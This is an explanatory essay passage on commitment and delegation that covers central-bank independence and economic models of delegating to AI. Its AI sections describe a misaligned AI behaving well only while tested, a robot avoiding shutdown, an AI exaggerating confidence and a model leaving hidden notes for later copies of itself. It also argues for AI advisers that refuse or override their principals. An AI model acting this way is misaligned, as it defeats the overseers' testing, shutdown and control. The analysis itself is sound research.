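Rogoff's argument requires people to expect less inflation because a cautious banker is in charge, but these comparisons don't test that step. A direct test would have to measure expectations before and after a cautious banker arrives or leaves for reasons unrelated to the economy.

Grebe and Tillmann (2025), in *Inflation Expectations and a Conservative Central Banker*, studied how German households reacted when Jens Weidmann unexpectedly announced in October 2021 that he would resign as president of the Bundesbank. His resignation also meant leaving the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), where he was a well-known advocate of tighter policy and had criticised the ECB's bond purchases. In household surveys, the news made people much less certain about future inflation and significantly reduced their trust in the ECB.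 The effect on the average inflation rate they expected was inconclusive.

Rogoff's model depends on average expected inflation, so the most direct test available doesn't confirm his mechanism. The test isn't strong evidence against it either, because Weidmann had one vote on a council of 25 and his departure could change policy only slightly. The announcement also left open who would replace him, which could explain why people became less certain about inflation without expecting more of it.

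Weidmann's resignation may also have been too closely related to policy to serve as a natural experiment. OMFIF's *Weidmann waves the hawkish white flag* (2021) points out that he was the fifth German council member in a row to leave early, and that two of the others had resigned in 2011 in protest at the ECB's policy. Weidmann left two and a half years into an eight-year term. Households may have read his resignation as a sign that he had already lost the argument. They would then have been responding to news about the ECB's policy as well as to the loss of his vote.

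Expectations moved more clearly in Brazil, where the central bank abruptly reversed its policy. *Abrupt Monetary Policy Change and Unanchoring of Inflation Expectations* (2024) found that both short-run and long-run inflation forecasts rose immediately, and that forecasters disagreed more. They also expected lower interest rates at every horizon. A one-off stimulus would raise inflation for only a few years, so the higher long-run forecasts suggest that forecasters thought the bank cared less about its inflation target than they had believed. This supports the assumption that people watch for signs of what a central bank wants, but the forecasters were reacting to a change in policy, and nobody had been appointed or dismissed.

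### Political pressure and the Federal Reserve

Governments can also pressure a central bank without changing its law or its governor. Carola Binder, in *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), used analysts' country reports to track such pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. Politicians nearly always wanted looser policy, as the theory predicts. Even banks with strong legal independence came under pressure, and pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Inflation may also cause some of the pressure, because politicians are more likely to complain when a bank is raising interest rates to fight it.

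The United States has provided a harder test since 2025. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook. He cited allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Cook denies the allegations and calls them a pretext. No earlier president had tried to fire a sitting governor, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*.

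On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while she fought her dismissal in court. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that letting the president remove her immediately would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment", as the Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) explains that the ruling rested on procedure, because the statute required Trump to give Cook a chance to answer the charges and he had not done so. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they would justify removing her.

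It also said in a footnote that Trump could try again if he gave Cook notice and an opportunity to respond. In October he set up a committee of three of his own officials to hold a closed hearing and advise him on whether there was cause to remove her. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the latest date for the hearing. On 17 November Cook's lawyers said she would not attend and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She was then still on the board, and both sides' lawyers had asked the district judge to put the court case on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

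Rogoff's argument requires independence only to last longer than most wage agreements. By that standard, the law has worked so far. Trump had not removed Cook fifteen months after his first attempt, and that was easily long enough for workers and firms to notice he was trying.

On the day of the Cook ruling, the Court upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute required cause for that too. Six justices held that such protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 91-year-old precedent. They made an exception for the Federal Reserve, and Roberts pointed to a history of independence that went back to the country's first central banks. The two officials had similar statutory protection, so the wording of the law cannot be what protected Cook. To judge in advance whether an agent was safe from override, an observer would have had to predict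 how the justices would treat each institution, and Cook's case was decided by one vote.

Trump had other ways to influence the bank, but they haven't yet brought him what he wanted. The Justice Department opened an investigation of the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, and dropped it in April 2026, according to Financial Express' *Trump sets up committee to investigate Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. Trump also threatened to fire Powell if he stayed on the board after his term as chairman ended in May. Powell stayed on the board, and Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, replaced him as chairman. In September the bank raised interest rates. The Straits Times quotes an analyst, Krishna Guha, who thinks Trump blames the rest of the board for constraining Warsh.

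The September increase suggests that the bank did not give in completely to the threats. But it may have yielded a little, like the banker in Lohmann's model, and might otherwise have raised rates earlier or by more.

The president is also only part of the principal here. Congress wrote the law and could repeal the protection, which a president cannot do alone. So the dispute has tested whether a determined president can get around a law that Congress has left in place. It is consistent with the studies that found delegation more credible when several bodies can each block a change, but it provides little evidence about a government whose leader also controls the legislature and the courts.

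### Central banking in the laboratory

Researchers rarely see the same central bank with and without the ability to commit, but they can create both conditions in a laboratory. Duffy and Heinemann (2018), in *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, had 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh play for money in a game based on Barro and Gordon's model. They described the game as moving water between two containers so that the students would not act on their opinions about inflation.

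Each group had one banker and four forecasters. The first container stood for unemployment and held about 140 litres at the start of a round, while the second stood for inflation and was empty. The forecasters guessed how much water the second container would hold at the end, and the computer added their average guess to the first. The banker then moved up to 80 litres from the first container to the second, and a random flow moved another 20 on average. Forecasters earned more for accurate guesses. The banker's points were

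6000 − 2(*first container* − 120)² − (*second container* − 40)².

Suppose the starting amount and the random flow are both average. If the forecasters expect 40 litres and the banker moves 20, the containers end up with 140 and 40 litres, and the banker earns 5,200 points. But after the forecasts are made, the banker could earn about 5,733 points by moving about 33 litres. Forecasters who understand this will guess higher, until they expect 80 litres and the banker moves 60. The first container then again holds 140 litres, but the second holds 40 litres too much, which corresponds to the inflation bias in the running example. The banker earns only 3,600 points.

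The students played many rounds together, with an 83 percent (five in six) chance of another round after each one, so a banker could try to build a reputation. In theory, that chance was high enough for good behaviour to last. It had to be at least 80 percent if the forecasters never saw how much the banker had moved, but only 25 percent if they did.

Duffy and Heinemann compared ordinary discretion with five other arrangements. Under commitment, the banker had to fix the amount before the forecasters guessed. In three others, the banker kept discretion but could announce a nonbinding plan, had the choice revealed after each round, or both. In the fifth, the forecasters learned the starting amount of water before guessing. The table shows the banker's payoff as a percentage of the payoff from the best possible policy.

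| Arrangement | All rounds | First 15 rounds | Last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Discretion | 63.9 | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| Discretion with announcements | 82.1 | 90.9 | 72.8 |
| Discretion with choices revealed | 65.2 | 70.3 | 60.6 |
| Discretion with both | 66.0 | 71.3 | 62.9 |
| Discretion with starting amount known | 66.8 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

(Where bankers made announcements and also had their choices revealed, the last two columns cover 12 rounds each.)

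Bankers who could commit moved an average of close to 20 litres. Under ordinary discretion, the average was statistically indistinguishable from 60 litres, the prediction for a single round with no reputation at stake. Revealing the banker's choices made no clear difference, although it should have made a reputation much easier to keep. Announcements helped at first because forecasters partly believed them, but the benefit faded as the students gained experience.

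This is good evidence that the bias appears when someone has the goals the model assumes and cannot commit. It can't show that real central bankers have those goals, because the experimenters chose them. They paid students for chasing extra output, since a student earned more by getting the first container down to 120 when the natural level was 140. The results therefore don't refute McCallum's view that some central bankers refrain from chasing extra output.

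Under every form of discretion, forecasters guessed too low on average, a systematic error that rational expectations rules out. With ordinary discretion, the error averaged about 6 litres in the first 15 rounds and 3 in the last 15. With announcements, it averaged about 13 and then 9. People were learning, as Kydland and Prescott expected, but it took longer when bankers made promises to them. The low guesses also helped the banker by keeping unemployment below its natural level, so discretion did less harm than it would have if people had forecast correctly.

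When the starting amount was known in advance, bankers did about as well as under ordinary discretion, although theory predicts a lower payoff. In theory, forecasters build the banker's response to a shock into their guesses, so the response only changes inflation. The forecasts actually reacted about a quarter as strongly as the theory predicts.

The result on stability bears most directly on Rogoff's trade-off. Bankers with discretion could respond to shocks after the forecasts were in, so unemployment should have varied less under them.

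| Arrangement | Predicted standard deviation of unemployment | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Discretion | 12.2 | 19.5 |

Under discretion, unemployment varied more than it would have if bankers had moved the same amount every time and forecasts had stayed constant. The bankers responded to shocks in the right direction but only about half as strongly as they should have. Policy also changed with each new banker, and forecasts fluctuated, which disturbed unemployment as a shock would. Duffy and Heinemann conclude that credibility did not reduce flexibility. That agrees with the comparison of 16 countries, but inexperienced students taking turns as banker are probably worse at stabilising an economy than a professional staff. The experiment may therefore understate what a real central bank gives up when it commits.

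Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether reputation can replace commitment. Duffy and Heinemann describe a study by Arifovic and Sargent (2003) in which policymakers had discretion. In three quarters of the sessions, they eventually reached the low inflation that commitment would have produced, though some later slid back. Those policymakers did not see the forecasts before they acted, so they could not deliberately set inflation above what people expected. Duffy and Heinemann think this may explain the difference. Van Huyck and colleagues (1995, 2001) had one player tax the harvest of another, who decided how much to plant. Reputation replaced commitment only in part, and it worked better when planting was more profitable.

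None of these experiments let anyone appoint a banker with different goals, but Duffy and Heinemann's game would need only a small change to allow it. Theory predicts that if a banker lost twice as many points for missing the target in the second container, the excess there would fall from 40 litres to 20. Experimenters could then see whether forecasters who knew about the banker's payoff guessed lower, whether unemployment became less stable, and whether someone paid by the original formula would choose this banker and not overrule the banker's decision afterwards. Until someone runs such a test, the central claim about conservative bankers rests on theory and on indirect evidence from real central banks.

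### Keeping authority when delegation would pay

A principal may refuse to delegate even when delegating would benefit them. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested this in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), with a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. Two players each gained most from a different project. One held the right to choose the project and could give that right to the other. Both then decided how much to spend on finding out which projects were good. In some versions, the payoffs meant that a principal who cared only about money should delegate.

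Principals often kept the authority anyway and earned less as a result. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people value being in charge for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz, measured this more directly in a later experiment and found that people typically asked for more money to give up a decision than the decision was worth to them financially.

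Authority also changed how hard people worked, and by more than the theory predicts. Those in control put in more effort than would have maximised their earnings, while many subordinates put in too little to maximise theirs. If the chef in the restaurant example behaved like the players, authority would affect his effort even more, and Clara would lose more by keeping a decision she ought to hand over.

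The players in these games delegated to make better use of someone else's effort. A government that appoints a conservative central banker must also accept decisions it would like to reverse. If people are reluctant to give up authority even when the agent doesn't have to be more cautious than they are, governments may delegate less often than Rogoff's model recommends. The central banks that economists study would then come from the unusual governments that were willing to delegate.

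## Economic models of delegating to an AI whose goals are uncertain

The council in the reservoir example knew that its engineer preferred a water level 0.2 too low, so it knew where to put the floor. Uncertainty about the direction of his bias would not have increased its average loss. If he might instead prefer levels 0.2 too high, the council could add a ceiling of 0.8, which a cautious engineer never wants to exceed, and its average loss would still be 0.029.

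Uncertainty about the size of the bias does more harm. If the engineer is equally likely to share the council's goals or to prefer levels 0.4 too low, the best floor is about 0.28. This restricts an unbiased engineer unnecessarily and a biased one too little. The average loss is 0.044, compared with 0.037 if the council knew which engineer it had.

With an AI, the principal may know neither the direction nor the size of the agent's bias. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain that developers train AI systems to pursue goals but can't be sure which goals the systems end up pursuing. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five AI models choose working hours for a hypothetical worker in 4,500 runs. When told only to serve the worker, the models always chose the option with the highest score. When the instructions also included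 a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the highest-scoring option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Qwen moved in both directions. A user who had tested one model would have learned little about the bias of another.

Users may also be wrong about the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who delegate to an AI to save the effort of studying a problem, and shows how false beliefs about the AI's bias distort their decision to delegate.

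### Limiting what the AI can influence

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that either shares the principal's goals or wants to do as much harm as possible. A hospital must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows how many patients need treatment but not which ones.

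The hospital controls which other facts about the patients the AI receives. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the hospital treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report. An aligned AI tells the truth, while a misaligned AI can lie, but the hospital would catch a report that contradicted what it already knows.

In the paper's main example, 40 out of 100 patients need treatment, and the hospital provides a fact that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the hospital gains 40. At worst, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report agrees with the data because two thirds of 60 is 40.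 The hospital then treats the 60 patients who don't need it and loses 60.

A fact that singles out fewer patients limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. If the fact separates just under 20 patients from the rest, the AI can get only those patients treated. To get the others treated, it would have to claim that more than 40 of them needed treatment, which the hospital knows is false.

| What the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the weight on the worst case is |
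|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patients | 40 | −60 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20 patients | 20 | −20 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The weight on the worst case can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. The intermediate option is useful only when between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, each extra patient the AI can influence adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst, so the hospital should give the AI full use of the facts if the weight is below a half and no facts if it is above.

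A hospital with several kinds of patients should restrict the AI at a lower weight on the worst case for some groups than for others. If 65 percent of a group need treatment, the hospital should restrict the AI once that weight exceeds 1/8. If 52 percent need treatment, the threshold is about 0.48, because the restriction would leave the AI able to influence only 4 percent of the group.

The hospital can do better still if it can judge how informative a fact might be. Fudenberg and Liang find that when at most a third of patients need treatment, it should often choose facts that could prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove a patient doesn't. If 25 out of 100 need treatment and the hospital weighs the best and worst cases equally, the best such fact singles out about 13 patients. All of them need treatment in the best case, but only about 13 percent do in the worst case, so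 the hospital then loses about 10. It should keep using the AI until the weight on the worst case reaches two thirds.

The large losses in these examples come from an AI that recommends too much treatment. Without the AI, the hospital would treat nobody and get a payoff of zero, and an AI whose only fault was too much caution could do no worse than that. The hospital would still prefer an AI that shared its goals. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs and repeated decisions to future work.

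### Testing an AI that cannot remember

A principal might test an AI before deploying it, instead of limiting what it can do. But a misaligned AI that knows it is in a test can behave well until the principal deploys it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal that can erase the AI's memory between tasks and make the tests look exactly like the real task. The AI then has to behave well with the same probability in the tests and the real task.

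In the model, the principal gets *G* from the good action and −1 from the bad one. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the principal, while a misaligned AI gets *R* from the bad action and −1 from the good one. Everyone gets 0 if the principal doesn't deploy the AI. The principal can't punish the AI or restrict its actions.

Let *G* be 1 and *R* be 3, and suppose the principal deploys the AI only if it passes a single test. If a misaligned AI behaves well with probability *g*, its average payoff is

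*g*[3(1 − *g*) − *g*],

which is highest when *g* is 3/8. It therefore fails the test more often than not. If it had to pass nine tests, it would behave well 67.5 percent of the time, but would pass all nine only about 3 percent of the time. With enough tests, the principal can reject almost every misaligned AI and still deploy every aligned one.

That is the best the principal can do if *R* is no greater than 1/*G*. If *R* is greater, as it is here, a misaligned AI wants deployment enough to behave well up to *R*/(*R* + 1) of the time, or 75 percent, and the principal would gain 0.5 on average from deploying it. If the chance of misalignment is 20 percent, the principal gets 0.6 by deploying the AI without testing it, 0.8 by rejecting every misaligned AI, and up to 0.9 by making misaligned AIs behave well and then deploying them. The principal could get close to 0.9 by running many tests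 and promising to reject any AI that behaved well in fewer than about three quarters of them.

But the principal will be tempted to break this promise. If it expects a misaligned AI to behave well 75 percent of the time, it gains by deploying the AI whatever the test results were. An AI that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that, because of this time inconsistency, a principal that can't commit can't do better than rejecting every misaligned AI.

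A principal could also keep the AI unsure whether it is being tested, without erasing its memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works as well as erasing its memory if the principal can commit to it. Without commitment it is useless, because the plan sometimes requires the principal to deploy an AI that is certain to misbehave if it is misaligned.

The AI might also find clues about whether a task is real. If those clues are imperfect, a principal that can commit can still screen out misaligned AIs by running enough tests. It is less clear whether developers can reliably erase an AI's memory. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes secure hardware that would delete information after use, which might make forgetting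 easier to guarantee.

### When imperfect alignment is good enough

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI's better information makes up for its different goals. They assume that the principal and the AI both maximise expected utility and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently rich set of possible actions, a principal willing to hand over every possible decision needs almost perfect alignment. If she learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted, the AI would have to prefer one action to another whenever she then did.

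Delegating a single decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can look inside another box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared her goals, he would leave her box shut only after ruling out 8, and she would get 2.33 on average.

But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's. If it is 4 higher, he always opens the box, and she gets 2. If it is 3 lower, he is too cautious and opens it only after ruling out −5, so she gets 1.83. If the two cases are equally likely, her average is 1.92, and she should decide for herself. The paper's calculation omits two of Bob's gains but leads to the same conclusion. If there were also more than a one in five chance that Bob shared her goals exactly, she should let him decide.

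An AI might also have options that the principal lacks. Herrmann and colleagues show that access to better opportunities can outweigh misalignment, although an AI with more options can also do more damage.

Another of the paper's examples does not support its claim that a principal can benefit from a risk-averse agent. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Bob charges 50. His supposedly risk-averse utility function shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so he sometimes opens a box that a risk-neutral agent would leave shut. Before his fee, Alice gets at most about 23 on average, compared with 29 from an equally well-informed agent who cared only about the average payoff. After the fee, she would do better to make the decision herself.

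### Why an AI might leave its off switch alone

In these models, the principal worries about what the AI wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants only what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

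Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10 to the human, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 3 on average, because she approves the good plan and stops the bad one. Her override is valuable because it lets the robot use what she knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

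People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *m*, whatever the plan is worth, waiting is worth 3 − 8*m*, so the robot should wait as long as *m* is below 0.375. In the paper's own model of human error, mistakes are random but become less likely as more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

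Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ is how much the human's chance of approving the plan rises when the plan's value rises slightly, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting for her decision when it is uncertain about the plan's value and her decisions depend closely on that value. A self-driving car, for example, should ignore a toddler who tries to switch it off, because the toddler's decision doesn't depend closely on whether the car should keep driving.

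A robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot should then sometimes avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. In a simple example, the human can see whether conditions are good or bad, and only the robot knows whether its plan is risky or safe. Either plan is worth 6 in good conditions, but in bad conditions the risky plan is worth −10 and the safe one 4. All four combinations are equally likely.

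If the robot always asks, the human stops every plan in bad conditions, because plans are then worth −3 on average, and the overall average payoff is 3. If the robot asks only about risky plans and carries out safe ones, the average payoff is 4. In this example, the robot could also achieve 4 by always asking and saying which plan it had. In the paper's model, more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

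### What a predictable temptation changes

Random mistakes make the override less useful, but Tom's wish to drive home was not random. To see the difference in the off-switch game, suppose that at the moment of decision the human overestimates the value of every plan by an amount *k*.

If *k* is 4, she values the harmful plan at −6 and still stops it, so the temptation does no harm. If *k* is 12, she values the plan at 2 and always approves it. Waiting is then worth −2, so the robot does better by refusing the plan on its own. In this example, random errors gradually reduce the value of the override, while a predictable temptation has no effect until it is strong enough that she always approves the harmful plan.

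Once she approves every plan, *π*′ is zero. Under the formula, the robot then gains nothing by waiting, however uncertain it is, because her approval carries no information. In this case, the robot needs only the power to refuse. If she were instead tempted into stopping plans she would later wish she had approved, the robot would have to act against her instructions.

The robot also has to know that she is giving in to temptation and hasn't learned something it doesn't know. If it thinks she will approve anything with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3 − 5*q*, so it should refuse only if *q* exceeds 0.6. A robot that overestimated *q* would refuse plans that she had good reason to approve, and it might keep refusing even if she objected.

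Like Ruth, this robot shares the goals the human has when she isn't tempted. Sharing goals in this way would not help in the monetary example, because society's goals never change. An AI that shared them exactly would produce the same inflation bias as the benevolent central bank, and society would have no reason to switch it off.

The off-switch game omits this problem because nobody outside the game acts on a forecast of the human's decision. A more cautious AI could reduce the bias, as Rogoff's banker does, but only if people expected society not to overrule it.

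### What economists have left open

Hadfield and Koh list as open questions when AI agents should defer to people and how such deference would affect markets. They also ask what happens when people can choose the preferences of the agents that bargain for them. People often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager than they are to reach agreement. A human with exactly the right preferences is hard to find, but a developer could in principle give an AI those preferences. If both sides used such negotiators, they might miss agreements that would have benefited both, much as the two firms that hired aggressive managers both lost profit.

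AI agents might also be able to read one another's source code, which could make some commitments easier to verify. Theorists have shown that such programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where each side would otherwise do better by betraying the other. But Hadfield and Koh also report disagreement over whether current language models have stable preferences that developers can steer. If they don't, publishing an AI's intended goals would do little to help people predict what it will do.

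Some work from 2026 studies commitment, but mostly as a way to control the AI. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an AI that may act alone only if it reports enough confidence. If it has a 70 percent chance of success but needs to report 80 percent, a squared penalty for inaccuracy adds only 0.01 to its expected penalty when it exaggerates. It will exaggerate unless accuracy counts at least 100 times as much as the reward for acting. When some tasks are beyond its reliable ability, the AI can't always combine choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence honestly and acting without approval. It can stay honest and act without approval by choosing only safe actions, but Lovén and colleagues treat this caution as a loss of usefulness. They propose commitment as one remedy for the AI's incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't address the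 temptations the principal faces.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes contracts for personal AI agents that work for someone over many weeks. Designers could influence how much weight an agent gives the future by deciding whether it keeps its identity, memory and reputation. This resembles Rogoff's suggestion of giving central bankers long terms, but the contracts are meant to influence the agent, not to restrain the user.

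Other papers study principals or agents with weak self-control, but don't give an AI authority over the principal. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) looks for a policy on new technology that a regulator would still want to follow later. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) reverses Tom and Ruth's roles: a clear-sighted principal guides an agent who gives too much weight to the present. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) comes closer to Tom's problem. Schrage objects that the usual theory treats the principal as a single self, when an AI agent may serve someone whose selves want different things.

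None of these papers models a principal that chooses an AI more cautious than itself and gives up the right to overrule it. No such model seems to have appeared in 2026, but the literature is new and scattered, so one may exist. Such a model would have to combine Rogoff's assumption that people respond to the decisions they expect with Fudenberg and Liang's assumption that nobody can be sure of the AI's goals.

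## When an AI adviser that cannot be overruled would help its principal

The theory of delegation implies six conditions under which a principal should want an AI adviser that it cannot overrule:

1. The principal can foresee a temptation, meaning something it will want to do later and would now like to rule out.
2. The agent's caution works against that temptation.
3. Whoever has to rely on the agent knows what it will do.
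4. Surprises are small or rare enough that an inflexible agent does little harm.
5. The principal cannot take the decision back, or can do so only at a cost or after a delay.
6. No simpler remedy, such as a cap or a penalty, would work as well.

A principal that only wants the AI's knowledge does not meet the first condition, and should ask for advice or delegate within limits. Some of the other conditions can partly fail. For example, if a takeover is possible but unlikely, the principal keeps much of the gain. But if the agent is cautious in the wrong direction, giving it firmer authority makes the outcome worse.

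### A person who hands over a spending limit

Ben comes closest to meeting all six conditions. He gives the future too little weight once he has the money. Suppose he lets an AI adviser approve or refuse any spending above a monthly limit. He can foresee the temptation to spend, and an adviser with the goals he has when he plans ahead will oppose it. Only Ben has to know what the adviser will do, because nobody else's actions depend on it.

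Suppose Ben wants to exceed the limit ten times a month. One is for a real need, such as a car repair, and is worth 50 to him. The other nine are impulses that each leave him 4 worse off by his own later judgement. The adviser correctly distinguishes needs from impulses 80 percent of the time. Ben could instead set a limit that he can lift by paying a fee of 5 each time.

| Arrangement | Ben's payoff if each impulse feels worth 3 at the time | Ben's payoff if each feels worth 20 |
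|---|---|---|
| No limit, or an adviser he can freely overrule | 14 | 14 |
| A limit that nobody can lift | 0 | 0 |
| A limit he can lift for a fee of 5 | 45 | −36 |
| An adviser he cannot overrule | 33 | 33 |

When the impulses are weak, the fee works best because he pays it only for the repair. The adviser would have to be right about 94 percent of the time to match it. When the impulses are strong, he pays the fee every time and regrets nine of the ten purchases. A fee above 20 would again stop him from acting on them but leave him with less than 30. So the adviser is most useful to someone whose impulses are too strong for a fee to work well.

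The size of the emergency matters too. If the real need were medical treatment worth 500, Ben would get 464 with no limit and only 393 with the adviser, which would refuse the treatment one time in five. He can also probably get round the adviser by using another credit card.

Research on software that limits phone use suggests how people react to such arrangements. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) cite earlier findings that people easily click past weak limits and often abandon strict ones. The researchers gave 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube three versions of a video app, each for a week. One version opened with recommendations, another with a search box and most recommendations hidden, and the third let people switch between the two at any time.

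Median satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with the switch, 4.8 with search and 4.2 with recommendations. Ratings of how well the app served people's own goals followed the same order, but the gap between the switch and search on that second measure was small enough to be due to chance. People always used the version with the switch last, so familiarity may explain part of its advantage.

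The search version did not really bind anyone either, because participants could still watch YouTube on their phones outside the study app. They spent about two hours a week in the app, whereas before the study they had typically watched YouTube on their phones for about 87 minutes a day. The experiment therefore shows that a mild obstacle can help people who already want to change, but not how they would react to a limit they couldn't escape.

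An adviser could easily be cautious about the wrong thing. In the survey behind the experiment, 37 percent of the goals that 606 users gave were about watching less, and 51 percent were about watching different things. An adviser that only cut viewing time would have missed what many of them wanted.

Schrage proposes a compromise between obeying and refusing. He imagines a finance chief who tells an AI agent to flag any supplier contract renewal that raises the cost by more than 5 percent. At 11 p.m., the finance chief tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and asks which assumption, measure of success, constraint or trade-off has changed since the rule was made. The finance chief can still reverse the rule, because Schrage wants people to be able to learn and change their minds.

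This slightly discourages overrides, as Ben's fee does, but only if writing the explanation takes thought, and a tired executive could ask another AI to write it. Schrage accepts that a revision that takes no effort to fake is no commitment. He presents no data on whether the method works.

### A company that has promised not to release a product

When a company promises not to release a risky product, other people act on the promise, so its problem resembles the central bank's. Suppose customers will sign contracts worth 10 to the company if they expect it to keep the promise, and 4 if they don't. Once they have signed, a release earns the company another 3. Customers who understand this expect the release, so the company gets 4 plus 3, or 7. If they knew that an AI adviser would block the release and that the company couldn't overrule it, the company would get 10.

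Now suppose that one time in ten a rival releases something similar, and holding back then lowers the company's payoff by 12. Its average payoff with the adviser falls to 8.8. If a rival did this more than a quarter of the time, the company would do better without the adviser.

A contract could work even better. Customers would pay 6 less if they expected a release, so suppose the contract makes the company pay them 6 if it releases the product. The company then holds back in ordinary times, releases the product in the emergency, and gets 9.7 on average. But a product may also harm people who have no contract with the company. Protecting them requires something else, such as a regulator whose approval the company needs.

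The adviser's caution also has to fit the product. If the product repaired security flaws, delaying its release might be more dangerous than releasing it, and an adviser trained to avoid causing harm through a release could leave everyone less safe.

Of these conditions, a company developing its own AI is least likely to meet the binding grant, since it can retrain or replace the adviser. It can also change a written promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework". Anthropic had revised the policy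 three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

According to Firstpost, the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake.

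The theory can support either side. If Anthropic could have foreseen the competition in 2023, it gave up its plan under the kind of pressure that a commitment is meant to withstand. If events surprised the company, an adviser that enforced the original pledge would have held it to a plan that no longer made sense. An adviser with binding authority would have to determine which happened, and outsiders can't easily tell.

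Companies sometimes restrain themselves without such an adviser, but they can also decide when to stop. For example, OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### A head of government in a crisis

A head of government might be tempted to escalate an international crisis out of anger or to look strong at home. An AI adviser that cares more about avoiding war could be given control of the decision instead. Whether this helps the country depends on what the rival state wants.

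Suppose the rival fears that the leader will strike first and puts the chance at 30 percent. The rival would lose 10 in such a strike, so its expected loss from waiting is 3. If it strikes first, it loses only 2, but the leader's country loses 5. The rival therefore strikes. If it knew that the adviser would never allow a first strike, it would have no reason to attack.

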